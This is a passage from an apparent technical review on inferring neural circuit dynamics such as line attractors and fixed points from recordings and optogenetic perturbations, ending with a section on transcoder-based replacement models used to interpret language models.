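Strong inputs made the overall motion of the three circuits nearly the same, so a model fitted to average trajectories could reproduce any circuit's average motion while having the wrong fixed points. The residuals clearly distinguished the saddle from the other two. They distinguished the line attractor from the stable point less well, because a stable point with one slow direction has almost the same local dynamics as a line attractor.

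### Stable dynamics in prefrontal cortex

Galgali and colleagues applied the method to recordings from the prefrontal cortex of two macaques that judged the direction of moving dots and reported it with an eye movement. They had 164 sessions from one monkey and 80 from the other. To get enough trials, they aligned the sessions to 20 shared patterns of activity and pooled sessions with similar target positions. One pool contained 15,524 trials from 41 sessions. They fitted the residuals with eight latent variables and time steps of 45 milliseconds.

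The residual dynamics changed during the trial but were stable throughout. Residuals decayed faster around the eye movement than before it. A single session with 170 units and 875 trials for one choice gave broadly similar results when analysed with four latent variables and no alignment. The pooling therefore probably did not create the main findings.

Stability is evidence against a saddle in the region that the average trajectories crossed, because residuals would have grown along the saddle's unstable direction. It doesn't rule out a saddle elsewhere. It also doesn't settle whether the circuit has a line attractor or a stable point with slow decay, because with 45-millisecond steps, the eigenvalues for time constants of one second and ten seconds differ by only 0.04.

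The average activity rotated strongly during eye movements. Galgali and colleagues attributed this rotation to input from upstream areas, reasoning that rotation produced by the recorded circuit should also appear in its residuals. They first wrote that the residual dynamics "implies" an upstream source, and later only that it "suggests" one.

The weaker word is the better one. Take the earlier example of a cycle, dr/dt = r − r³ and dθ/dt = 1, which rotates without any input. In ordinary x and y coordinates, the Jacobian at the point (1, 0) is

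J = [−2, −1; 1, 0]

with a semicolon between its rows. Both eigenvalues are −1, and by symmetry the same is true everywhere on the cycle. An analysis of one moment at a time would find stable, non-rotating dynamics, even though the circuit produces the entire rotation. Multiplying the matrices A_t over a full turn would reveal the mistake, because a displacement along the cycle never fades. Galgali and colleagues acknowledge the underlying problem, which is that subtracting the average also removes any motion that the circuit itself produces on every trial.

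### Jacobians without locations

For the same reason, residuals can't be used to locate the circuit's fixed points. Fixed points are the states where f is zero, but subtracting the average removes f(z̄) along with the input. The residual dynamics have a fixed point at the average state by construction, wherever the circuit's fixed points are.

Two versions of the flip-flop show how much this leaves open:

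dz/dt = z − z³ + u,  dz/dt = z − z³ + 0.5 + u

The original system and the version with an added constant of 0.5 have the same Jacobian, 1 − 3z², at every state. If the input to the second is always lower by 0.5, the two produce identical activity on every trial. Without input, however, the original has three fixed points and can store a bit, while the second has only one, at about 1.19, because the negative stable point disappears when the constant exceeds 0.385.

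Therefore, even knowing the Jacobian perfectly at every state would not determine the number of fixed points. Knowing the input at one moment would resolve this example, because it would give f at one state, and integrating the Jacobian from there would give f everywhere else. In real recordings, the residuals reveal the Jacobian only near the average trajectories, so a fixed point inferred far from them would still be an extrapolation.

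### When the input varies between trials

Inputs from other brain areas also vary between repetitions, and the variations can last for many time steps. Suppose a recorded area x receives input from an upstream area e, whose own activity is driven only by independent random kicks η:

e_t = ae_{t−1} + η_t
x_{t+1} = bx_t + e_t

Here a and b are the eigenvalues of the two areas. The equation for x also gives e_{t−1} = x_t − bx_{t−1}, and substituting this into the other equations leads to

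x_{t+1} = (a + b)x_t − abx_{t−1} + η_t

Let C₀ be the variance of x in the steady state and C₁ the covariance between successive values. Multiplying the equation by x_t and averaging gives C₁ = (a + b)C₀ − abC₁, because η_t is unrelated to x_t. The slope for predicting x_{t+1} from x_t is therefore

C₁/C₀ = (a + b)/(1 + ab)

With a = 0.5 and b = 0.8, the estimate is 1.3/1.4, or 0.93. With time steps of 45 milliseconds, the recorded area's time constant appears to be about 610 milliseconds, three times its true value of 200. If b is 0, so that the recorded area has no memory, the estimate equals a, and the recorded area appears to have the upstream area's time constant. This error is closely related to the false self-connections caused by unrecorded neurons within a circuit.

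The formula is unchanged if a and b are swapped, so a fast area driven by a slow one looks the same as a slow area driven by a fast one. Using two earlier steps would recover both eigenvalues, but not which area each belongs to. Galgali and colleagues found the same ambiguity with rotations. When the upstream area had rotational dynamics and the recorded area did not, the residuals in the recorded area still rotated.

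Two-stage least squares does not remove this bias, because it assumes that past activity affects the next step only through the current state, and a persistent input violates that assumption. With one earlier step as the instrument and no measurement noise, the estimate in the example is 0.87, which is closer to 0.8 but still too high.

In the steady state, the inflated estimate stays below 1 whenever a and b do, because 1 + ab − a − b = (1 − a)(1 − b) is positive. It can briefly exceed 1 after a change. If a switches from 0 (no memory in the upstream area) to 0.5, with kicks of the same size, the estimate peaks at about 1.02 before settling at 0.93. Galgali and colleagues saw this kind of false instability in simulations just after a correlated input began.

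Inflation pushes eigenvalues up, so it does not undermine the finding that prefrontal residuals were stable. But it makes any slow direction hard to attribute to prefrontal cortex. Correcting for inflation would usually make the recorded area's dynamics less persistent, and so further from a line attractor of its own.

Feedback from another area can cause the opposite error. Suppose the recorded area follows x_{t+1} = 1.1x_t − w_t, and another area sends back w_t = 0.3x_t. Residuals then shrink to 0.8 times their size at each step, although the recorded area would be unstable by itself. The residuals correctly reflect the combined dynamics of the two areas, so a claim about stability applies to the recorded area by itself only if such feedback is weak.

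Differences in timing between trials are also a problem. In the opening example, if each trial were a slightly delayed or early copy of the average, with its input shifted by the same amount, the residuals would decay as e^(−t) in all three systems. The unstable system and the one with a continuum of fixed points would both appear to have a stable fixed point.

Recording several areas at once would reduce some of this ambiguity. Galgali and colleagues simulated a parietal and a prefrontal area and analysed their residuals jointly. One pattern of activity was confined to the prefrontal area when connections ran only from parietal to prefrontal, whereas the two areas shared the main patterns equally when connections ran both ways. But any unrecorded third area would create the same problem again.

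### Measuring some of the inputs

Experimenters can at least give the model the inputs that they control or measure. Consider an area without memory that follows a stimulus of constant strength s:

dz/dt = −z + s

The area's activity settles at z = s. If the input s varies between conditions and the modeller omits it, the activity seems to stay wherever it is, and dz/dt = 0 fits the later part of every trial. The fitted model then has a line attractor that the area lacks. In this case, residuals within one condition would reveal the error, because they would decay to zero instead of persisting as they would on a line attractor.

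A rhythmic input can similarly produce a false oscillation. If an area copies an input sin(ωt), its activity obeys x_{t+1} = 2cos(ω)x_t − x_{t−1} exactly, with ω measured per time step. A linear model without input can therefore reproduce the activity with a pair of eigenvalues of magnitude 1, which imply an oscillation that never fades.

Vahidi, Sani and Shanechi (2024), in *Modeling and dissociation of intrinsic and input-driven neural population dynamics underlying behavior*, developed a method for fitting linear models that uses measured inputs and prioritises neural activity related to behaviour. They tested it on 100 randomly generated systems with six latent variables, two of which affected behaviour. The method recovered the eigenvalues of those two using a model with only two latent variables. A method that used the input but not behaviour needed all six. Methods that did not use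 the input remained inaccurate even with eight.

In another simulation, the same artificial brain moved a cursor in three tasks: following targets around a circle, reaching outward and back, and reaching to random targets on a grid. Its dynamics were the same in every task, but models that did not include the target positions recovered different eigenvalues in each one. In the circular task, they recovered an oscillation close to 0.2 Hz, the rate at which the targets went around. The new method recovered the correct eigenvalues in all three tasks.

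Vahidi and colleagues then analysed recordings from three monkeys that moved a cursor to a series of targets. The recordings came from the primary motor cortex of two monkeys and the dorsal premotor cortex of the third, which performed a different cursor task. Models fitted with a focus on behaviour but without the targets had eigenvalues close to those of the target sequence. Including the targets changed the eigenvalues, improved the prediction of neural activity, and made the results similar across the three animals.

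The simulations are strong evidence that omitting an input can distort time constants. The evidence from the monkeys is less direct, because nobody knows the true eigenvalues of their neural dynamics, and similar results in different animals could come from a shared bias. Other brain areas also process the position of a target on a screen before the signal reaches motor cortex, so a model that uses the target position as its input may attribute those areas' dynamics to motor cortex. Vahidi and colleagues acknowledge that measuring every input is infeasible.

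Their models are linear, so they can't have several isolated fixed points. *BRAID* (2025) extends the approach to nonlinear recurrent networks, which can have several. It trains the networks to forecast activity as well as fit it. In nonlinear simulations, it accurately learned the intrinsic dynamics shared by neural activity and behaviour. Its tests assessed the learned dynamics and their forecasts, so they don't show how reliably such a network recovers fixed points.

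Supplying rich inputs can also make a model look better than it is. In one of Versteeg and colleagues' tests, the source network controlled a simulated arm and received continuous signals about the arm's muscles and position and about the target. All the fitted models received the same signals, and even a linear model reproduced the broad structure of the latent activity, although it had failed on the much simpler flip-flop task. The inputs already contained much of that structure, so the match was weak evidence that the model's own dynamics were right.

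### Two mechanisms for the same prefrontal recordings

Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024), in *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, found this ambiguity in a well-known set of recordings. Two monkeys watched coloured, moving dots for 750 milliseconds. Depending on the context, they had to report either the colour or the motion and ignore the other. The researchers fitted linear models of the form

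x_{t+1} = Ax_t + B_m u_m(t) + B_c u_c(t)

to the average activity in 36 conditions. They inferred the motion input u_m and the colour input u_c from the recordings, with a penalty on strong inputs. In one class of models, the recurrent dynamics A changed with the context, but the input directions B_m and B_c did not. In the other, A stayed the same and the input directions and strengths changed.

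Both classes predicted held-out conditions about equally well. A model in which only the starting state could change with context did much worse, so the data ruled out some explanations. A more flexible model that could represent nonlinear dynamics fitted the activity barely better than the linear models, which suggests the ambiguity was not due to a poor fit.

The models with a fixed A needed only modest changes in the input. In one monkey, the irrelevant motion signal was 38 percent weaker than the relevant one, and the irrelevant colour signal was 22 percent weaker. These reductions are within the range of some attentional effects in sensory areas. Changes in the input had seemed an unlikely explanation in earlier work on the same recordings, because the activity related to the inputs looked stable across contexts. The fitted models reproduced this apparent stability even though their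 inputs changed.

Both classes were equally good fits to an artificial network trained on the task. The network's inputs did not change with the context, so only the models with context-dependent dynamics had the right mechanism. The wrong class did show signs of fine-tuning, including a very large number of latent variables and extreme non-normal growth. Neither class showed such signs when fitted to prefrontal cortex, so this test did not determine which class was right there.

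The researchers fitted 100 models of each class from different random starts. Models within a class consistently had similar mechanisms, so agreement between random starts is no evidence that the class is correct.

The largest eigenvalue was close to 1 in both classes. It was about 0.98 in the models with fixed dynamics, and 0.96 or 0.99, depending on the context, in the others. These values correspond to time constants of about 2.5, 1.2 and 5 seconds, all longer than the 750 milliseconds analysed. This supports the existence of a slow direction, but not an exact line attractor, since activity with a time constant of 1.2 seconds would fall to 54 percent of its starting value over that period.

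The models also had many other fairly slow patterns. Between 35 and 55 percent of their eigenvalues had time constants above 224 milliseconds, compared with 20 to 22 percent in fits to the trained network. A single line attractor may therefore be too simple a description of this area, although persistent inputs from elsewhere could account for some of the slow patterns.

The timing of rotations is uncertain as well. Aoi, Mante and Pillow (2020), in *Prefrontal cortex exhibits multi-dimensional dynamic encoding during decision-making*, described an early phase of linear accumulation followed by rotational dynamics. By contrast, in the fits by Soldado-Magraner and colleagues, the recurrent dynamics rotated mainly early in the decision, and the later choice signals followed slow patterns with little or no rotation. Rotation in the average activity can come from the input, the circuit or both,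 so the two descriptions of the activity need not conflict even though they suggest different mechanisms.

Residuals might have helped to decide between the two classes, but the experimenters had recorded only a few neurons at a time and combined their averages afterwards, so the data contain no population-wide residuals. However, the two classes predict different responses to a deliberate perturbation. In simulations, a brief perturbation along some directions grew before it faded if the dynamics depended on context, but faded without growing if only the inputs depended on context.

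## Perturbing the recorded system

Natural variability perturbs a circuit only weakly, and in directions that the experimenter doesn't choose. Optogenetics lets researchers choose the perturbation by making selected neurons produce a light-sensitive protein, then exciting or silencing those neurons with light. In the clearest example, from the mouse hypothalamus, one group fitted models to recordings, reported an approximate line attractor, and later stimulated the neurons thought to form it.

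### What each mechanism predicts

Suppose a fitted model has one slow direction. An experimenter could perturb the neurons that carry the slow pattern or, separately, neurons that carry a fast one.

| Mechanism | Push along the slow direction | Push in a fast direction |
|---|---|---|
| Exact line attractor | Lasts indefinitely | Fades quickly |
| Stable point with one slow direction | Fades slowly | Fades quickly |
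| Feedforward chain | Lasts until the activity has passed through the remaining stages | Fades quickly |
| Slow processes inside single neurons | Fades slowly, but only in the stimulated neurons | Fades quickly |
| Sustained input from another area | Fades quickly | Fades quickly |
| Separate stable points | Returns if small, switches to another point if large | Fades quickly |

All six mechanisms would produce the same response to a push in a fast direction, so such a push can't show that the slow direction is a line attractor. It can show that the model is wrong about which directions are fast.

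To tell a chain from a line attractor, an experimenter has to compare the effects of pushing different neurons. In a chain of D stages, each with time constant τ, the effect of a push to the first stage lasts about Dτ, while the effect of a push to the last stage lasts about τ. The activity in a chain also moves to different neurons as it persists, whereas on a line attractor the pattern keeps its shape. Projecting the activity onto a single latent variable can hide this movement.

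### A line attractor for aggression

Nair, Karigo and colleagues (2023), in *An approximate line attractor in the hypothalamus encodes an aggressive state*, analysed calcium recordings from six male mice that met male intruders. The neurons were in the ventrolateral part of the ventromedial hypothalamus, where stimulation can trigger attacks. The researchers fitted switching linear models with seven or eight latent variables and three or four linear rules.

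One latent variable was much slower than the rest. Nair and colleagues give its time constant as over 50 seconds in the summary and over 100 in the main text. Its activity was low while the mouse sniffed the intruder, higher during dominance mounting and highest during attacks. About 20 percent of the neurons contributed to it. Among the 14 mice, those with longer time constants spent more of their time attacking (r² = 0.77).

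The researchers treat any line attractor score above zero as a sign of a line attractor, but every model whose two longest time constants differ has such a score. A better test came from sessions in which they removed one intruder and introduced another 30 to 60 seconds later. The new intruder's arrival pushed the activity away from the line, and the activity soon returned to nearly the same position. But the new intruder also supplied fresh input, which could have helped restore the earlier level.

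Nair and colleagues write that a definitive test requires perturbing the neurons. They describe the attractor as leaky and say that only perturbations can show whether the slow dynamics arise in the recorded area or depend on other areas.

### Stimulating five neurons at a time

Vinograd, Nair and colleagues (2024) then ran the test in *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state*. The microscope required the mice's heads to be fixed, and head-fixed mice can't fight, so the mice watched an aggressive male attack a submissive one. Recordings from freely moving mice had suggested that watching was a reasonable substitute for fighting. About 70 percent of the neurons that contributed to the slow dimension were the same whether a mouse fought or watched.

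The researchers removed the other mice and spent 15 to 20 minutes fitting a model with two latent variables, one slow and one fast. They then chose five neurons with large weights on one of these variables, replacing any that did not respond to light. The mouse sat in darkness while a laser stimulated the five neurons for two seconds at a time, with 20 seconds between pulses.

In eight mice, activity along the slow dimension rose with successive pulses to slow-dimension neurons, but stopped rising after the third. It decayed slowly after each pulse and did not return to its starting level before the next. In seven mice, pulses to fast-dimension neurons caused brief responses that returned to baseline before the next pulse.

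Vinograd and colleagues also combined the two kinds of pulse, first moving the activity along the slow dimension and then stimulating fast-dimension neurons. The activity then returned to where the first stimulation had left it instead of to the baseline. This is evidence against a single stable point with only fast dynamics around it. Stimulating random neurons with no weight on either dimension had no such effects.

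When the researchers gave the fitted model the same pulses, it also predicted about 85 percent of the variance in the response. This prediction is much stronger evidence than a good fit to the original recording, because the model had never received such pulses.

### What accumulating pulses can distinguish

The central result is that activity persisted for at least 20 seconds and the effects of the pulses accumulated. We can calculate what several circuits would do in this experiment if we assume that each pulse adds one unit of activity and that the experimenter sums the activity of all the neurons at the end of each 20-second interval.

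| Circuit | Pulse 1 | Pulse 2 | Pulse 3 | Pulse 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact line attractor | 1.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| Slow direction with a time constant of 100 seconds | 0.82 | 1.49 | 2.04 | 2.49 |
| Three-stage chain, 20 seconds per stage, pulses to the first stage | 0.92 | 1.60 | 2.02 | 2.26 |
| Unconnected neurons with a time constant of 20 seconds | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.57 |

The chain and the 100-second slow direction give nearly the same values, although every time constant in the chain is 20 seconds. Even the unconnected neurons accumulate some activity, which levels off at about the third pulse, as the real activity did. The levelling off may mean that the line attractor has a finite length, as Vinograd and colleagues interpret it, but a time constant well below 100 seconds would have a similar effect.

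The time constants they set out to explain, about 50 to 200 seconds, come from models fitted to recordings made while the mice watched the fight. In the stimulation experiment, they mainly compared the baseline with the intervals after each pulse. Recording for several minutes after the last pulse would give a more direct estimate of the time constant. After five minutes, about 5 percent of the activity would remain if the time constant were 100 seconds, whereas all of it would remain on an exact line attractor.

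### Can a chain explain the result?

A chain is an unlikely explanation if the synapses are fast. If each stage has a time constant of 0.1 seconds, holding activity for 20 seconds takes about 200 stages. But Vinograd and colleagues themselves argue that signalling between these neurons is slow, with a time constant of about 20 seconds. At that speed, three stages would be enough to reproduce the accumulation in the table.

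The connections they measured don't rule this out. They stimulated single slow-dimension neurons and recorded the responses of others. In 36 percent of the pairs, the response was larger than any that a slow-dimension neuron produced in a fast-dimension neuron. They take this as evidence of dense connections within the slow ensemble. But in a chain of three equal stages where each neuron excites the whole next stage, the second neuron is downstream of the first in a third of all ordered pairs, so such a chain would produce about the same overall density.

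The direction of the connections is more informative. In a chain, if neuron A excites neuron B, B does not excite A, directly or indirectly, whereas in a line attractor with symmetric connections the influence is equal in both directions. Stimulating both members of each pair could test this and also show whether some neurons consistently produce longer-lasting responses than others, as they would in a chain.

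### Slow neurons and outside input

Two results are evidence against explaining the accumulation by slow processes confined to the stimulated neurons. The accumulation remained when Vinograd and colleagues excluded those neurons and all others within 50 micrometres, which the light might have reached directly. Slow- and fast-dimension neurons also had similar decay times in their spontaneous calcium signals, so the calcium indicator probably did not cause the difference between the two groups.

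These controls leave open a slow process in the receiving neurons. If a brief signal from one neuron keeps another active for 20 seconds, the second will accumulate pulses without any feedback. The researchers' preferred explanation combines slow signalling with feedback. In their model, the time constant of an excitatory network is

τ_n = τ_s/|1 − λ|

where τ_s is the time constant of transmission between neurons and λ is the largest eigenvalue of the connection matrix. To reach 100 seconds, fast transmission of 0.1 seconds needs λ = 0.999, and raising all the connections by 1 percent makes the activity run away. With transmission of 20 seconds, λ = 0.8 is enough, and the same 1 percent increase changes the time constant only from 100 to 104 seconds.

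This is a good reason to favour slow transmission, but slow transmission also makes the circuit less like a line attractor. It gives the circuit a memory of 20 seconds, which feedback lengthens only fivefold, to 100 seconds. The circuit has one stable point, with one direction along which activity returns to it slowly.

Across eight mice, the fitted time constant correlated strongly with a measure of connection strength (r² = 0.87), which the researchers treat as evidence that connections stabilise the attractor. They measured connection strength as the area under the response of other slow-dimension neurons after the third pulse. That area grows when responses last longer, even if the connections are no stronger, so the correlation is partly between two measures of persistence.

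The experiment gives better evidence against sustained input from elsewhere. The fighting mice were gone, the recorded mouse was in darkness, and the experimenters controlled when the activity began. An area that only relayed an outside signal would not have retained the effect of the pulses. But the stimulated neurons could have activated another area that sent signals back, in which case the slow dynamics would come from a loop between the two areas.

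When researchers silenced the premotor cortex in one hemisphere of the mouse brain, activity related to the planned movement quickly recovered, but it did not recover when they silenced the area in both hemispheres. Recovery from a perturbation therefore doesn't prove that the perturbed neurons can restore their activity by themselves, because they may need input from elsewhere.

In a later review, *The neural computation of affective internal states in the hypothalamus*, Nair, Vinograd and colleagues (2025) still describe the attractors as approximate and treat the cellular and circuit mechanisms as open questions. That reading is fair because the experiments establish a slow direction but not a continuum of fixed points.

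### Mating and neuropeptides

*Encoding of female mating dynamics by a hypothalamic line attractor* makes a related claim about female mice during mating. The slowest time constant averaged 111 seconds across 15 mice, and the next slowest averaged 25 seconds. In three freely moving mice, the researchers used light to briefly silence neurons in the hypothalamic area. Activity left the fitted line while the light was on and returned to it afterwards. A model fitted without the stimulation periods and the 20 seconds after each one predicted these returns.

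They also tested whether the activity depended on contact with the male. They stopped him from mating for one to five minutes by stimulating neurons in his brain, and the female's activity along the slow dimension stayed high throughout. The male was still present, so his smell could have contributed, although single-cell activity was less persistent when he was confined behind a perforated barrier.

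On days when the females were not receptive, the average line attractor score fell from 1.9 to 0.05. The fitting method therefore doesn't find a line attractor in every recording from this area. But the study found that neurons in the slow dimension peaked at different times during mating, and the researchers conclude that the gradual rise is a property of the population. A feedforward chain would also produce neurons that peak one after another, so it would be worth checking whether they keep the same order after stimulation.

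Neuropeptides are good candidates for slow transmission because they act through receptors that can change a neuron's activity for a long time. In *A line attractor encoding a persistent internal state requires neuropeptide signaling* (2024), Mountoufaris, Nair and colleagues used gene editing to disrupt the receptors for oxytocin and vasopressin in the hypothalamic neurons that control aggression. The mice attacked less, persistent activity decreased, and the fitted model no longer had a line attractor.

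This shows that peptide signalling is necessary for the slow dynamics in adult mice, but not how the circuit uses the signal. Removing the receptors would shorten the memory whether the circuit is a feedback network, a short chain with slow stages, or a group of neurons that respond slowly but have no feedback.

### Discrete memories in frontal cortex

Perturbations more easily distinguish a line attractor from separate stable points. After a push of any size, the flip-flop's state ends up at one of its two memories, whereas a state on a line attractor stays where the push left it.

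Inagaki, Fontolan and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Discrete attractor dynamics underlies persistent activity in the frontal cortex*. Their mice had to remember during a delay whether to lick left or right. Without perturbation, activity in the frontal cortex moved toward one of two end points, one for each direction. After brief optogenetic perturbations, it usually returned to the original end point. Occasionally it moved to the other end point, and the mouse then licked in the wrong direction.

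The activity did not stay wherever the perturbation had left it, which is evidence against a line attractor for this memory. The experiment is also valuable because it links neural activity to behaviour. A switch in activity preceded a specific error, whereas the hypothalamic stimulation caused no obvious change in the head-fixed mice's behaviour. However, the silencing experiments show that the stable points may depend on both hemispheres.

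### Pushing motor cortex away from its usual activity

In *Direct neural perturbations reveal a dynamical mechanism for robust computation*, O'Shea, Duncker and colleagues (2022) asked whether motor cortex can generate almost any pattern of activity or only the few that a task needs. They stimulated monkeys' motor cortex with light or electrical current during reaching and recorded the surrounding neurons. They concluded that a low-dimensional dynamical system shapes motor cortical activity during reaching.

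Perturbations are useful here because unperturbed reaches say little about the dynamics away from the usual activity. A low-rank model fills that gap by assumption. In a linear version with connections MNᵀ, a displacement δ from the normal trajectory follows

τ dδ/dt = −δ + MNᵀδ

If δ is orthogonal to every column of N, the last term is zero and the displacement fades with time constant τ. Most random displacements of a large network are nearly orthogonal to those few columns, so the model predicts recovery from them before anyone fits it to data. That prediction needs to be tested separately in each circuit.

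The kind of stimulation also matters. *Electrical but not optogenetic stimulation drives nonlinear contraction of neural states*, a 2022 conference abstract from the same group, reported that electrical stimulation pulled different states of motor cortex closer together, while optogenetic stimulation did not. A model that treats stimulation as a constant added to the state would represent this contraction as part of the circuit's own dynamics. For example, if a pulse halves the difference between the states in two trials, a circuit that would otherwise have preserved that difference could appear to lose half of it through decay.

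### When interventions make the dynamics identifiable

Perturbations also give access to properties that a recording alone cannot determine. Tolle and colleagues model an intervention as replacing part of the latent state:

x_{t+1} = m_t ∘ g(x_t) + Bu_t + ε_t

Here u_t is the known stimulation, B determines which latent variables it reaches, and ∘ is entrywise multiplication. The mask m_t is 0 for stimulated variables and 1 for the others, so a stimulated variable does not depend on the past for that step.

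Under the conditions described earlier, the dynamics are identifiable up to an affine map even without interventions, but interventions add information about the individual latent variables. Suppose a fitted variable is a mixture, x₁ + 0.5x₂, and an intervention replaces only x₁. The mixture still depends on the past through x₂, which contradicts the model's assumption that a stimulated variable does not depend on the past.

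Excluding every such mixture requires, for each pair of variables, at least one intervention that reaches one variable but not the other. Three interventions can be enough for eight variables. Suppose the variables are numbered from 0 to 7 in binary, and each intervention reaches the variables that have a 1 in a different digit. Any two numbers differ in at least one digit, so the three interventions separate all 28 pairs. The theorem also requires that every latent state can occur under every intervention.

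Experimenters rarely know in advance which latent variables a stimulation will affect. Adding stimulation sites makes it more likely that some site separates each pair of variables. Repeating the same stimulation does not, so two variables can remain mixed even after a very large number of identical pulses.

The model defines an intervention as replacing a variable's value, and optogenetic pulses may not do that. In the hypothalamus, a second pulse added to what remained of the first, whereas replacement by two identical pulses would have brought the variable to the same level each time. A model of that experiment therefore has to treat stimulation as adding to the state, which the theorem about individual variables doesn't cover.

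### Simulated decisions with interventions

Interventions may help in estimating fixed points mainly because they move the system to states it would not otherwise visit. Tolle and colleagues simulated a point attractor, a line attractor and a system with two stable points, which correspond to competing theories of decision-making. Each data set had 40 trials of 20 seconds, with an average of 15 interventions per trial and ten simulated recording channels.

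In the two-state system, the slow variable follows

dx/dt = −0.6x³ + 2x + 0.1

The system has stable points near −1.80 and 1.85 and an unstable point near −0.05. A linear model trained on interventions had only one fixed point. A nonlinear model trained on the same interventions recovered the overall flow and the movement on both sides of the threshold. In an illustration with another two-state system, a nonlinear model trained without interventions failed to recover transitions between the stable states. Recovering the dynamics required both interventions and a suitable model class.

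For each model, the researchers plotted the flow field from the best of ten training runs, which they chose by comparing the model's Jacobians with those of the true system. They couldn't do this with a real recording, because the true system is unknown. The average results still favoured the nonlinear model for the two-state system.

They also simulated the FitzHugh–Nagumo equations, a simple model of a neuron that fires repeatedly. With their parameters, the system has one unstable fixed point inside a cycle. The linear models also had a fixed point, but it was stable, so their activity spiralled inward and stopped. The nonlinear models recovered the cycle. Continuing the simulation after an intervention revealed this difference, which counting fixed points would have missed.

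Tolle and colleagues then applied the method to recordings from the prefrontal cortex of macaques and from electrodes in human brains. The models predicted responses to electrical stimulation that were not in the training data, including responses to stimulation at one site left out of training in the human data. This is good evidence that the models can predict responses, although nobody knows the true fixed points of the recorded systems.

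### Choosing which neurons to stimulate

An experiment can include only a limited number of stimulations, so researchers want to choose the most informative ones. In the simplest case, the variance of an estimate along a direction is inversely proportional to the amount of stimulation in that direction. If two directions receive shares p and 1 − p, the total variance is proportional to

1/p + 1/(1 − p)

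This is smallest, at 4, when the shares are equal. With shares of 0.9 and 0.1 it rises to about 11.

Equal stimulation of orthogonal directions can still be inefficient in a non-normal circuit, because the neurons that express a slow pattern may not be the ones that drive it most strongly. Consider

dz₁/dt = −z₁ + 10z₂,  dz₂/dt = −2z₂

The slower pattern consists of activity in z₁ alone and decays with a time constant of 1. A push of 1 to z₁ excites this pattern with strength 1, while the same push to z₂ excites it with strength 10 and makes z₁ rise to 2.5 before decaying. An experimenter who stimulated only z₁, because it carries the slow activity, would miss z₂, the more effective target.

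This matters for the hypothalamus experiments, which selected neurons by how strongly they expressed the slow dimension. When Vinograd and colleagues stimulated single fast-dimension neurons, activity in the slow-dimension neurons tended to rise gradually. They describe the trend as not significant, although one of the comparisons they list has a P value of 0.03. A larger experiment could establish whether some fast-dimension neurons feed into the slow dimension.

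Müller and colleagues compared ways of choosing stimulation targets in simulated linear circuits. Each had 100 neurons but only three latent variables, whose eigenvalues gave time constants of 3.3, 5 and 10 times that of a single neuron. The researchers kept these eigenvalues fixed and strengthened the one-way connections to make the circuits more non-normal. After every stimulation, they refitted the model and used it to choose the next target.

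Their Hybrid method spreads stimulation evenly across orthogonal directions, while their Balanced method divides it equally among the input patterns that most directly excite each latent pattern. The table gives the average number of stimulations each method needed to estimate the latent dynamics as accurately as 1,000 random ones did.

| Circuit | Hybrid | Balanced |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 16 | 25 |
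| Weakly non-normal | 24 | 25 |
| Strongly non-normal | 42 | 19 |

Two existing methods needed 116 and 313 stimulations in the strongly non-normal circuit. Balanced was less efficient than Hybrid for estimating the full 100-neuron connection matrix. It needed about 193 stimulations to reach the comparison level, while Hybrid needed 88. The best targets therefore depend on whether the researcher wants to estimate the slow latent dynamics or all the connections.

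Researchers can also use fitted networks to choose which neurons to perturb in nonlinear circuits. *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* (2026) describes a simulated experiment in which a network's gradients identified the few neurons with the strongest effect on a simulated mouse's movement. If the network has the wrong mechanism, an experiment that relies on it may miss the neurons that would reveal the error. Müller and colleagues reduce this risk by choosing one stimulation in five at random.

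Every neuron in their benchmark was recorded and could be stimulated, so the benchmark did not test the case in which unrecorded stages make a chain resemble a line attractor. A useful extension would be to hide most of the neurons and measure how many stimulations each method needs to tell the two circuits apart.

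## Replacement models of artificial neural networks

The units of an artificial network are often hard to interpret. A single neuron in a language model, for example, may respond to several unrelated topics. Researchers therefore often study a replacement model, which imitates part of the network with units that are easier to label. The original network remains available, and perturbing it is much easier than perturbing a brain, so researchers can test whether a close imitation works in the same way.

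### How a transcoder replaces part of a language model

Most language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or parts of words). For each token, a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, and each layer adds to these numbers in two steps. First, attention copies information from earlier tokens, in amounts set by the attention pattern. Then a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each token separately.

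A transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input, using a large set of units called features, only a few of which are active for any token. A sparse autoencoder also has features, but it typically reconstructs its own input. It therefore describes what the activity contains, while a transcoder is also a hypothesis about how the MLP computes its output.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature reads from one layer and contributes to the predicted output of that layer's MLP and all later ones. If x_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, the features a_ℓ and the predicted output ŷ_ℓ are

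a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ x_ℓ),  ŷ_ℓ = D_{1→ℓ} a_1 + … + D_{ℓ→ℓ} a_ℓ

JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves larger ones unchanged. The matrices E and D hold the input and output weights. Training minimises

Σ_ℓ |y_ℓ − ŷ_ℓ|² + λ Σ_i tanh(c |d_i| a_i)

where y_ℓ is the MLP's true output and d_i lists all the output weights of feature i, across every layer it writes to. Because tanh levels off at 1, the second term roughly counts the active features. The constant λ sets the strength of this sparsity penalty.

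A full replacement model, as Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* uses the term, replaces all the MLP outputs with predictions of them, so errors in early layers affect later ones. Ameisen and colleagues' largest transcoder for an 18-layer model had 10 million features and gave the same most likely next token as the original model on 50 percent of test prompts. They excluded prompts where the original model's prediction was wrong or had a confidence above 80 percent.

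A local replacement model applies to a single prompt. The researchers run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, the factors that rescale the residual stream, and the MLP outputs. They subtract the transcoders' predictions from the true MLP outputs to get an error term for every layer and token. They then run the transcoders in place of the MLPs, adding the error terms back as constants and holding the recorded attention patterns and scaling factors fixed. The output matches the original model's exactly, and the input to each transcoder feature is a sum of linear contributions from earlier features, the tokens and the error terms. A diagram of these contributions is called an attribution graph.

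The exact match is not evidence that the transcoder is right. A transcoder that always predicted zero would also match, because the error terms would then contain the entire MLP outputs. The error terms have the same effect as a freely chosen input in a dynamical model.

Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph can also omit the part of the computation that matters. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. The graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B in the prompt but did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct. That step affected the answer through the attention patterns, which the graph does not explain.

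### What corresponds to a spurious fixed point

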